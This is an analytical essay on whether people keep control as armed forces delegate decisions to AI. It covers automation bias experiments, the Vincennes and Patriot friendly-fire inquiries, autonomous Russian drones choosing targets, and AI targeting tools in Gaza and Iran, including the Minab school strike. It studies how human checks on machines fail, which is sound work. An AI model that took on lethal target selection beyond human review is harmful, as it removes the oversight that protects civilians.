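*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) makes a similar case about command. Johnson thinks that people who cite Boyd's loop pay too much attention to speed. Boyd put the most weight on "orient", the step in which people use their experience, their culture and recent events to make sense of what they see. Moving quickly doesn't help a side that gets this step wrong, because it will only make its mistakes sooner.

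Data also cannot answer some of a commander's questions, such as which interests are worth soldiers' lives or when to sue for peace. There is hardly any data on nuclear crises, so a machine would have to learn from simulations. Johnson thinks people cope better because they can reason from a few odd facts to the most likely explanation and improvise when a plan fails. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026), a more recent sceptic, expects AI to improve planning and short-term forecasts but finds that the data needed to prevent a surprise attack is often unavailable.

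AI progress has made much of this argument outdated. The eight conditions fit programs that learn one task from many examples. The language models of late 2026 learn from an enormous range of text, reason at length about new problems, and can explain their answers, although the explanation may not be the real cause of the answer. They can also find and repair software faults far faster than a programmer could during a battle. That weakens one of Parnas's objections, but a program that rewrote itself in the middle of a battle would be running untested code. Lindsay dismissed general AI as science fiction. Johnson confined his argument to narrow AI and accepted that a general system could complete the whole loop without people.

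The point about missing information is stronger. However intelligent a machine is, it cannot see what its sensors missed, and the enemy will keep hiding and lying. But human commanders lack the same information. To show that people will keep the job, a sceptic has to establish that a tired commander does better with bad data than a machine does. Lindsay's table does not establish this, because it compares the machine only with ideal conditions.

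Asking what "AI" can do in war may also be a mistake. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that criticisms of one kind of military system do not always apply to another. A program that recognizes tanks may fail when the enemy covers them with branches, but we can infer very little from that about a program that schedules supply convoys.

Even if Lindsay and Johnson are right about performance, an army can use a machine that works badly. Lindsay observes that contractors and armed services have reasons to oversell AI. In the table from Goldfarb and Lindsay, "automation is risky" describes what happens when armies automate a task without enough data, but armies may do so anyway. Poor data would then be a cause of lost control. Lindsay also expects AI to work best where institutions are strong, including in censorship and surveillance by authoritarian governments.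 His argument is therefore no reassurance to people who fear that their own government will stop needing them.

### Earlier forecasts that failed

In the 1960s, American planners expected aircraft to shoot each other down from a distance with guided missiles, making a fighter pilot's skill much less important. The armed forces therefore largely stopped teaching dogfighting and bought the F-4 fighter without a built-in gun. Herr reports that in the first half of the air war over Vietnam, the Navy and the Air Force each lost one aircraft for every two they destroyed.

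The Air Force blamed its technology and spent its money on better missiles and aircraft. The Navy blamed its training and set up the school known as TOPGUN, where pilots practised realistic combat. The Navy had been destroying two enemy aircraft for each one it lost. From 1970 to 1973 it destroyed more than 12 for each loss, while the Air Force's ratio did not improve. The services did not fight identical battles, so training may not explain the whole difference, but given these figures, it is hard to believe that pilots had become marginal.

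Herr's other cases also concern people who did better than automation, or did better with it:

- The payments company PayPal failed to build a program that caught fraud by itself, and succeeded with one that helped people search the data.
- After losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov began to organize games between teams of people and computers. People with fairly simple programs beat specialized supercomputers.
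- During the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, a helicopter crashed almost at once and neighbours began to approach. The soldiers had to adapt while trying not to kill unarmed women and children.
- In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported a handful of American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real attack would be larger, saw no confirmation from ground radar, and declared a false alarm. The satellites had seen sunlight reflecting off clouds.

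Petrov's case is the best evidence here that people can keep control, and not just that they remain important, since one person's doubts may have prevented a nuclear war. His reasons were simple enough for a programmer to have written as rules, but apparently nobody had thought to.

Military theorists have overestimated other technologies too. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, recalls the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet, who argued in the 1920s that bombers alone could break an enemy's will. In the Second World War, no country surrendered because of strategic bombing alone.

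A record of failed forecasts is a reason to distrust the next one, especially its date, but it is weaker evidence that the event will never happen. People who predicted the missile age were more early than wrong, since missiles improved and later accounted for most victories in air combat. The list of failures also leaves out forecasts that succeeded. For example, ships' crews no longer try to shoot down incoming missiles by eye.

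Herr expected that in 2030 the human brain would still "substantially outperform computers in the highest level cognitive tasks", and that planning, intelligence analysis and command would almost certainly remain human work. Four years before that date, AI models already match or beat specialists at many of the hardest intellectual tasks. His example of a car that could not pick out a traffic light without help is out of date. He also said that machines would have to outpace human-computer teams to prevail. They have done so in chess, where a human partner now adds little or nothing to the best programs. His example of the bin Laden raid is still relevant, because the raid also required hands and legs, and robots have improved much less than software.

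Herr also reports an Air Force experiment that suggests a limit to how long people can keep watch effectively. Volunteers monitored a screen for small aircraft icons flying towards each other. Their accuracy fell by about 5% every ten minutes, to 85% of the starting level after 40 minutes. A group that received a weak electric current through the forehead kept up its performance, so Herr hopes technology will improve the people on watch as well as the machines.

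### What Chinese military writers expect

Chinese officers have argued over the same questions while preparing to use AI on a large scale. CNA studied 52 articles that official Chinese outlets published between October 2017 and December 2020. Most of the writers expected people to remain dominant, and 34 of the articles discussed people and machines working as a team. Some writers appealed to Marx and Mao's teaching that people decide wars. Others said people are better at predicting what an enemy will do, seizing an opportunity and finding a machine's weak point. One thought total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race".

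A minority expected machines to eventually replace people completely, because war would become too fast and complex for the human brain. One of them predicted that roles would reverse, with people supporting the decisions of machines.

The size of the majority is weak evidence, because a writer in a Party newspaper has good reason to agree with Mao, and CNA cautions that the articles may not reflect what the army is building.

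Takagi, a Japanese colonel, later read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the army's official newspaper published in 2023. He found 132 that discussed the military use of AI, and many warned about biased data, accidental first strikes and weapons that escape control. Some writers held that people would rule the battlefield until the singularity arrived. Others expected AI to take over decisions in three phases. It would first advise commanders, for example by finding similar wars in history, then write whole operational plans, and finally dominate decisions from planning through to combat. One reason they gave was that AI had outscored 90% of the people who took the American bar exam, but that is weak evidence that AI could command forces in war.

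Takagi concludes that the Chinese army knows the limits of AI well and is betting that AI will create kinds of war in which those limits matter less. One article suggested that new forms of war could make many problems of conventional warfare irrelevant, much as cars ended London's seemingly insoluble problem of horse manure. An army can therefore accept most of the sceptics' claims about machines and still pursue military AI.

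The majority in CNA's study gave several reasons that show only that people will matter, not that they will keep control. One was that AI will always need people to invent, design and build it. Landmines need people for this too, yet nobody controls whom a landmine kills. Another was that war remains a conflict between people, which would be true even if machines did all the fighting and people only suffered the results.

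Some writers who expected people to stay in command gave them little to do once fighting began. In one article, people would deploy the weapons, choose the targets, assign the missions and define success, and the weapons would then scout, strike and assess the damage on their own. The people in command would have little control if the battle ended before they could change their orders.

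## Does a person who can only approve or veto still have control?

Armed forces often promise to keep control by having a person approve every attack. If that approval works as a check, an army can automate every earlier step and still decide what it hits. Even then, a person who can only approve or veto has less than full control, because a veto can stop a bad attack but can't direct the software to a target it overlooked. The veto would still be valuable if people used it well. Official inquiries into two well-known disasters describe approval failing in nearly opposite ways.

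### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off towards it. The flight was 27 minutes late and had left from an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes after takeoff, the ship shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

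According to the tapes, the Aegis system's data were correct. The aircraft climbed steadily and was at almost 13,000 feet when the ship fired its first missile. The aircraft's transponder, a device that answers coded radio queries, sent a civilian code throughout the flight.

The crew believed that an F-14 fighter was diving at them. The identification operator had seen a military code on a separate display and called out an F-14. The code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. He had selected the airliner as it took off, but he had to move the area the display read from by hand, and it kept taking readings from the airport for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. Another operator then attached the label "F-14" to the aircraft on the large screens in front of the captain. A third began to call out that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. The captain's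 adviser on air defence passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. He later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable.

Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats, with one gun jammed and the ship turning so hard that equipment fell off the desks. George Crist, the general in charge of US forces in the region, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

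The investigators concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed", and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. They thought stress had played a major part, along with "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort what they see to fit what they expect. They held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle, and recommended that nobody in the Navy face discipline. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the F-14 label had made much difference. He argued that without it the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

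This differs a good deal from Singer's account, which treats the case as people deferring to a computer. He writes that the computer gave the aircraft an icon that made it look like an F-14, that the crew trusted the computer over the hard data, and that none of the 18 people on the command crew would challenge it. But the hard data were in the computer, a person had added the F-14 label, and the crew trusted each other rather than the computer. One officer did jump up and say "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. Singer also says the crew could fire without asking anyone more senior, but Rogers did ask, whether or not he had to. The admiral in charge agreed, on condition that Rogers warned the aircraft first. But he had no live data from the ship, so his approval rested on confidence in Rogers and Aegis.

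The Pentagon was investigating its own crew and weapon, so its opinions deserve some suspicion, but the tapes are hard to dispute. They don't fully clear the machine, because a machine can work as designed and still be badly designed. The large screens could not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on a smaller display that Rogers did not usually read himself. Crowe wanted a simple indication of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Rogers had full authority and made the decision himself, but he depended on frightened crew members for the information he most needed, and they had got it wrong.

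### The Patriot batteries in 2003

In the Patriot cases, the machine was wrong and the people went along with it. Early on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men aboard. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

The crew's radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried its transponder and got no answer. They then had about a minute to decide, which is still longer than the "few seconds" in Singer's account.

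Neither the battery's crew nor the men flying the Tornado knew that its transponder had failed. The battery's crew also lacked the codes for a second kind of query, which all coalition aircraft used. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because its programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent.

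The inquiry listed all of these as contributory factors, along with the aircraft's route, the rules for opening fire and the crew's training. The US Army had taught Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that a separate American investigation found the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

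Another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing its pilot, after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot a substantial success against real missiles but thought its operating methods were badly suited to this war. The system ran largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days crews faced only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

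With so many friendly aircraft flying, even very good software would raise many false alarms. Suppose it recognizes every real missile and mistakes a friendly aircraft for one on one sortie in 10,000. Over the month it would give nine true alarms and about four false ones. A crew could correctly believe that the software almost never mislabels an aircraft, yet nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. The actual share was lower. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly aircraft at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which matches two out of eleven.

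The Army also found that Patriot officers had lost some of the skills they needed to check the machine. After 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles, some of the skills for tracking everything else in the sky "have atrophied", according to a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). This partly supports the premise that delegation is hard to reverse, though according to the briefing the cause was the Army's choice of training, not automation as such.

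### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Experiments can more directly measure how often people accept a machine's bad advice. Accidents can't show this, because nobody investigates when a crew rightly overrules the machine. Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. They call the opposite failing algorithm aversion, in which a person rejects advice that deserves trust.

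Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some participants read that this adviser had been tested extensively, and others read that it was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

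People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, those who knew least about AI switched about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with moderate knowledge and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, and more knowledge corrects this. People also switched more often when the task was harder or the adviser was described as well tested, and less often if they had done well in the practice rounds.

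These figures measure how much people rely on advice, not how often it misleads them, since someone who switches to the right answer has used the advice well. The participants also had good reason to take advice, because they could barely tell the aircraft apart. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5.

Soldiers might do better. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test in 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%. The cadets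 had done much better in practice before the test, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people mistrust machines much more often than they over-trust them. That conclusion looks doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their count of 516 trials for the cadets is almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which cadets got any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%). If they counted all of those rounds, the 45% includes many people who had nothing to change because their first answer was right and the AI agreed with it.

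The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. This is sensible, and Kahn and colleagues count it in the cadets' favour. In the experiment, though, the description gave no indication of whether the advice was right. Real test results could mislead an officer in the same way if the tests did not resemble the war.

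The cadets were volunteers earning a few bonus points and were not under fire, so the 8% figure may be too low for a crew in combat. The study's design also could not detect errors of omission.

### What makes people trust too much or too little

Reliability can make people trust a machine too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Someone who has checked 500 correct recommendations in a row has learned to see checking as a waste of time, so better software can weaken the human check on it. Hard tasks and too little time add to the problem.

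People are more likely to reject good advice from a machine if they have no experience of AI, if they are confident in their own skill, or if they have seen the machine fail, even when it is usually reliable. An air-defence crew that has just heard about the Tornado might hesitate to fire at a real missile.

Organizations can also lead operators to trust a machine too much. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organization, not the operator's psychology. This largely describes the Patriot crew. They had the formal power to hold fire, but the Army had trained them not to use it in such a case.

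### Two reviewers with the same procedure

Suppose a system recommends 100 targets and is wrong about five of them, and a person must approve each one. A careful reviewer catches 80% of the errors, while a rushed one, perhaps the same officer on a busier night, catches 20%. For simplicity, neither rejects a sound recommendation.

| | Careful reviewer | Rushed reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 5 | 5 |
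| Errors caught | 4 | 1 |
| Errors let through | 1 | 4 |
| Total approvals | 96 | 99 |

Both reviewers are qualified and follow the same written procedure for every attack, but one lets through four times as many mistakes as the other. Their approval rates are 96% and 99%, so a commander who looked only at those would struggle to tell the reviewers apart. The commander could compare them by slipping known errors into the queue during exercises and counting how many each reviewer catches.

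With N recommendations, an error rate e and a reviewer who catches a share c of the errors, the number of mistakes that get through is

N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose engineers cut the software's error rate from 5% to 1%, and the commander responds by asking for 1,000 recommendations a day instead of 100. The reviewer now has a tenth of the time for each one and catches 20% of the errors instead of 80%. The number of errors the reviewer misses rises from one a day to eight, even though the software is more accurate.

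A reviewer can also be too suspicious. If the careful reviewer also rejected a fifth of the 95 sound recommendations, the army would not act on 19 of them. That may be acceptable for strikes on buildings, because the army can look again the next day, but failing to fire at 19 real incoming missiles is far worse than firing at a few false alarms.

### Whether training, design and time can restore the check

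Approval can be made to work better. The cadets' results are consistent with training helping, but the cadets also started with more knowledge of AI, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Design probably matters as much. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs push people to verify a recommendation independently, while simplistic explanations can make misplaced trust more likely. After the Vincennes inquiry, the US defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. An upward arrow beside the label "F-14", showing that the aircraft was climbing, might have been enough to make Rogers ask a question.

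The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. The Army therefore had some chance to take back part of the control it had delegated, and nine missiles in a month would have left plenty of time for a slower procedure. But the Board also expected future wars to be more demanding, with Patriot fighting missiles and aircraft at once. A crew might need to check carefully on a quiet night but let the machine run in a mass attack, and somebody would have to notice in time when one began.

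More time helps a reviewer only if they can use it to learn something. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited more than a minute longer. During that time he heard that it was descending, which was false and made him more likely to fire. Some of the crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had worked out that it was a commercial flight, and the frigate's captain had judged it no threat to his own ship. This information could have saved the airliner, but it did not reach Rogers.

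Unaided people also make such mistakes, so it would be unfair to compare machines with a perfect soldier. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an article for the Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers who were 20 hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to shoot, and they hit the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded.

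Ramos thinks that software that compared the sources and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still wants people to make the lethal decisions in close ground combat, because a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and he thinks computers lack the judgement to tell these apart. His own case shows that machines could help a person decide without replacing them, though it doesn't show that people have enough of that judgement.

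Approving other people's reports is an ordinary part of command. Commanders seldom see the target themselves, and they keep some control by asking several independent sources. If three observers are each wrong one time in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together one time in a thousand. If two of them are repeating the first, all three will be wrong one time in ten. Four men on the Vincennes thought the airliner was descending, and Crowe noted that they may not have reached that belief independently.

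Someone who approves a machine's recommendation can get the same protection only from evidence that didn't come through the machine, such as a second radar or a call to headquarters. The Patriot crew had one such test, the transponder query, and it failed. Copies of a program also share the same faults. When a tired platoon leader misjudges a ridge, the officer on the next ridge may still judge correctly. The coalition had about 60 Patriot units in 2003, and if they all used the same broad criteria, any of them could have misclassified a descending Tornado as a missile. Their crews would have been little safeguard against that error if they had all learned to trust the software.

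## How much have armed forces delegated in the wars since 2022?

Air-defence systems such as Patriot automated a narrow job. Since 2022, in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, software has done part of the work at every step of an attack, though people still seem to have chosen or approved most targets. The main exception is a group of Russian drones, and most of the evidence about them comes from Ukraine, which is fighting them.

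| Step | What machines have done | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Find and identify | Labelled possible targets in satellite and drone images (United States, in Iran) | Official statements and demonstrations |
| Decide | Listed suspected fighters for officers to approve (Israel, in Gaza) | Reporting based on six intelligence staff; the army disputes it |
| Decide | Matched targets with the units and weapons best placed to hit them (United States, in Iran) | Official statements and demonstrations |
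| Decide | Picked a target with no operator (Russia, in Ukraine) | Recovered hardware, described mostly by Ukrainian officials |
| Strike | Steered to a target that an operator had picked (Russia and Ukraine) | Recovered hardware, soldiers' accounts and reporting |
| Assess | Read damage reports and drew up new target lists (United States, in Iran) | Reporting |

### How jamming moves decisions onto the drone

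The pilot of an ordinary attack drone watches its video and steers it by radio. A jammer near the target drowns out the pilot's commands with noise, and it becomes more effective as the drone approaches, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of the same power is 500 metres from it, with nothing in the way, the jammer's signal reaches the drone (10,000/500)² = 400 times as strong as the pilot's. The link therefore tends to fail in the last seconds of flight, when the pilot is still correcting the aim.

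Armies first automated the last seconds of a drone's flight. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes how this works on the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made largely of foam and plywood. The operator locks on to a target in the video. Software then tracks that part of the picture by its contrast and movement and steers the drone towards it, even if the link to the operator is lost. The software does not classify what it is following, so it cannot distinguish a tractor from a tank. Because a person chooses the target, the Molniya, like a homing missile, is not an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense.

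This kind of delegation is now routine. All mass-produced versions of the Molniya have the homing software, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. That month it also launched about 400 Lancets, which are more sophisticated and cost around $50,000 each, compared with $300 to $5,000 for a Molniya. Ukraine also has drones with homing software, according to a Reuters report cited by the Russian business magazine Expert.

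The military benefit appears to be large. In an earlier study reported by Breaking Defense (2025), Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, a unit needs five to ten drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it.

Manufacturers' claims need more caution. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, said one had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, an apparent success for the Lancet's upgraded guidance. But Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told Bondar's institute that the flight path looked as if a person was steering.

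Jamming also blocks satellite navigation, so engineers built some drones to navigate without it. The V2U, the Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, flies low using a laser altimeter and stored terrain profiles. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still carried mobile-phone modems, which suggests that an operator had at least some contact with them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other radio link.

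A drone without a radio has no link for the enemy to jam. But nobody can lock it on to a target or call it off either, so it has to fly to a fixed point or choose a target itself. Singer's officers wanted autonomy as a backup for a robot that had lost its link, whereas the V2U's designers made it fly without one from the start.

Some drones trail a long fibre-optic cable that carries the operator's commands and is immune to jamming. An army can use them to keep a person in control under heavy jamming, but the cable is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive and cannot stay in the air as long.

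### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

Observers were still cautious in mid-2025. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) described Russia and Ukraine as racing to develop drones that use AI, partly to get around jamming. By April 2026, Bondar thought Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat, the V2U, whose onboard computer looks for vehicles, infrastructure and human activity.

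On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation of the attack. According to Ukrainian officials and experts, an operator had programmed the drone to fly to the station and then pick its own final target, such as a propane tank. It was one of about six drones flying together, none of which was sending radio signals.

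Investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator on the drones they examined, so a person probably could not have been steering them. This doesn't prove that the drone chose its target, because a cruise missile can also fly to stored coordinates without a radio. The evidence that it chose is the unencrypted code on its computer, which the Ukrainian experts said listed the kinds of object it had learned to recognize and attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed people. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its Jetson Orin, a robotics module that costs a few hundred dollars, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

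If the Ukrainian account is right, this was an autonomous weapon by the UN chair's distinction, because people specified only a class of objects. But the drone failed to get around a building on the way to its tank and blew up against the wall. *Maszyna sama wybrała cel i zabiła. Ten dzień zapisze się w historii* (2026), on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, calls this the first time a machine rather than a person decided to kill civilians. That goes too far. A person sent the armed drone to a petrol station, and three people died because it flew badly. The Russians left the choice of tank to the drone and gave up any chance of stopping the attack, but they still chose the place, which mattered most to the victims.

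The Insider reports that Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. Her study had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, so whether this case was the first may depend on what counts as documented.

Ukraine is testing such weapons too. Mykhailo Fedorov, its defence minister until July 2026, is the only source for the claims that Ukrainian systems which select their own targets attacked fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that no civilians died.

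### Swarms

A group of drones is a swarm only if each drone adjusts to what the others do. That normally requires radio, which the enemy can jam, so armed forces face the same pressure to delegate control to a swarm as to a single drone.

Bondar describes V2U drones flying in groups of six or seven at staggered heights. If air defences shoot one down, the others scatter and regroup. Each has distinctive markings on its wings, and she suggests that the drones recognize one another by camera, though she says this is an inference. The flocking is weak evidence of anything sophisticated, because the simulated birds in Adams's article flowed around obstacles with only three rules.

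In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a crowd of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. This would be the clearest case of a group of machines choosing a target, but an operator might have redirected them. The attack happened before the versions without modems appeared, and Spider's Web reports that the early V2U used AI only in its final approach.

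More ambitious swarms have remained plans. From 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt promoted an aircraft that would direct up to ten small drones and reassign their tasks in flight. Bondar found no evidence that anyone had used it, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Ukraine's defence industry was still trying to build autonomous swarms in November 2026, according to the Lithuanian broadcaster TV3. According to Expert, swarms are held back by crowded radio channels, the limited computing power each drone can carry, and the operator's attention, which is the staffing problem described above.

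### Lists of people in Gaza

In Gaza, the dispute is about intelligence software that did not control weapons. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call published an investigation based on the testimony of six Israeli intelligence staff. According to Expert's summary, the staff said that a system called Lavender had helped identify about 37,000 suspected members of armed groups, and that officers spent about 20 seconds checking a recommendation before authorizing a strike. The Israeli army rejected these conclusions and said that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence.

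At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in

37,000 × 20 / 3,600 ≈ 206 hours

or 26 working days of eight hours. At ten minutes each, the same officer would need 771 working days. The army did not necessarily review or attack everyone on the list, so these figures show only how much labour a short check would save.

The two accounts describe different amounts of delegation. If officers began with independent intelligence about a person and used Lavender to look up the rest, the decision was largely theirs. If they began with a name from Lavender and had 20 seconds to review it, they could hardly do more than look for an obvious mistake, and automation bias would make even that less likely. Calling Lavender a database doesn't settle which happened, because a database can also produce a list of names. The testimony of six insiders is substantial evidence that some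 officers worked in the second way, but it can't establish how common this was.

### Maven in the war against Iran

The United States has been much more open about its software. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have computers search drone video that nobody had time to watch. It led to the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that now covers almost the whole kill chain. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the program using official demonstrations and Palantir's documents. Image-recognition software finds possible targets in live satellite and drone pictures and puts a yellow box around each. An analyst checks the label. The program then proposes forces that could attack and ranks them using their distance, the fuel they need and the time they would take. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen.

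When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven also included a large language model, Anthropic's Claude. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that commanders could use it to list targets by type and rank them by importance, and that after an attack the system could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. It also drafted a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Ranking targets and arguing that a strike is lawful are close to what Goldfarb and Lindsay called judgement, which they expected to remain with people.

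According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, gave the official position that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when, and said AI had cut work that took hours or days to seconds. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reports an interview in which Palantir's technology chief, describing his own product, went further and called the campaign the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI. The Pentagon and Palantir would not comment on how well Maven had performed, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

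The best evidence of how much labour Maven saves comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had drawn on more than 2,000. Much of the saving may come from faster data gathering rather than hastier decisions. Drew Cukor, the project's first director, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering, an analyst could examine about 33 times as many targets and give each one as much thought as before.

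It is harder to say how much Maven increased the bombing. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Cooper described the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which planners prepared without Maven. The two comparisons are hard to reconcile, though Cooper may not have meant the number of targets. The number of aircraft and missiles also limits how many targets a force can hit in a day.

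### One target every 86 seconds

In November, Gulf News quoted a researcher who spoke of "as many as 1,000 targets per day", or about one every 86 seconds. That figure is right as a maximum, but the usual pace was slower.

| Period | Targets a day | Average gap between targets |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| After three weeks | 300 to 500 | About 3 to 5 minutes |
| First 38 days (13,000 targets) | 342 | About 4 minutes |

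None of these gaps is the time that a person spent reviewing a target. A factory that finishes a car every minute doesn't build a car in a minute, because it has many cars on the line at once. If W teams each spend H hours on reviews and there are N targets, the average time for each target is

W × H / N

Three hypothetical armed forces, each with 1,000 targets, could produce the same number of explosions on the first day of a war but spend very different amounts of time on each target. One team working around the clock that day would have 86 seconds per target. Fifty such teams would have 72 minutes. Ten teams working eight hours a day for the 30 days before the war would have nearly two and a half hours.

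In Iran, planners had prepared at least some targets in advance. CNN's sources, cited in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), said analysts had been updating old records before the attack and had not finished. They had started with mobile and more dangerous targets and left many fixed sites largely unchecked. Reviewers therefore probably had longer than 86 seconds for some targets, while others may have had no fresh review. Prepared lists presumably shrink as a war goes on, so targets in the third week could have had less review than those on the first day, even though the pace had fallen by half or more.

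### The school in Minab

One of the unchecked sites was a Revolutionary Guard compound in the town of Minab. On the first day, American missiles hit an elementary school beside it. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, though Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

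The school had once been part of the compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the two. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a different system from the database that planners used for the strike list. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports, citing CNN's sources, that the targeting software carried warnings that some records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway to save time.

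Another failure, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg, was that some staff had expected Maven to notice outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself (The Free Press Journal, *Minab School Strike*). Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

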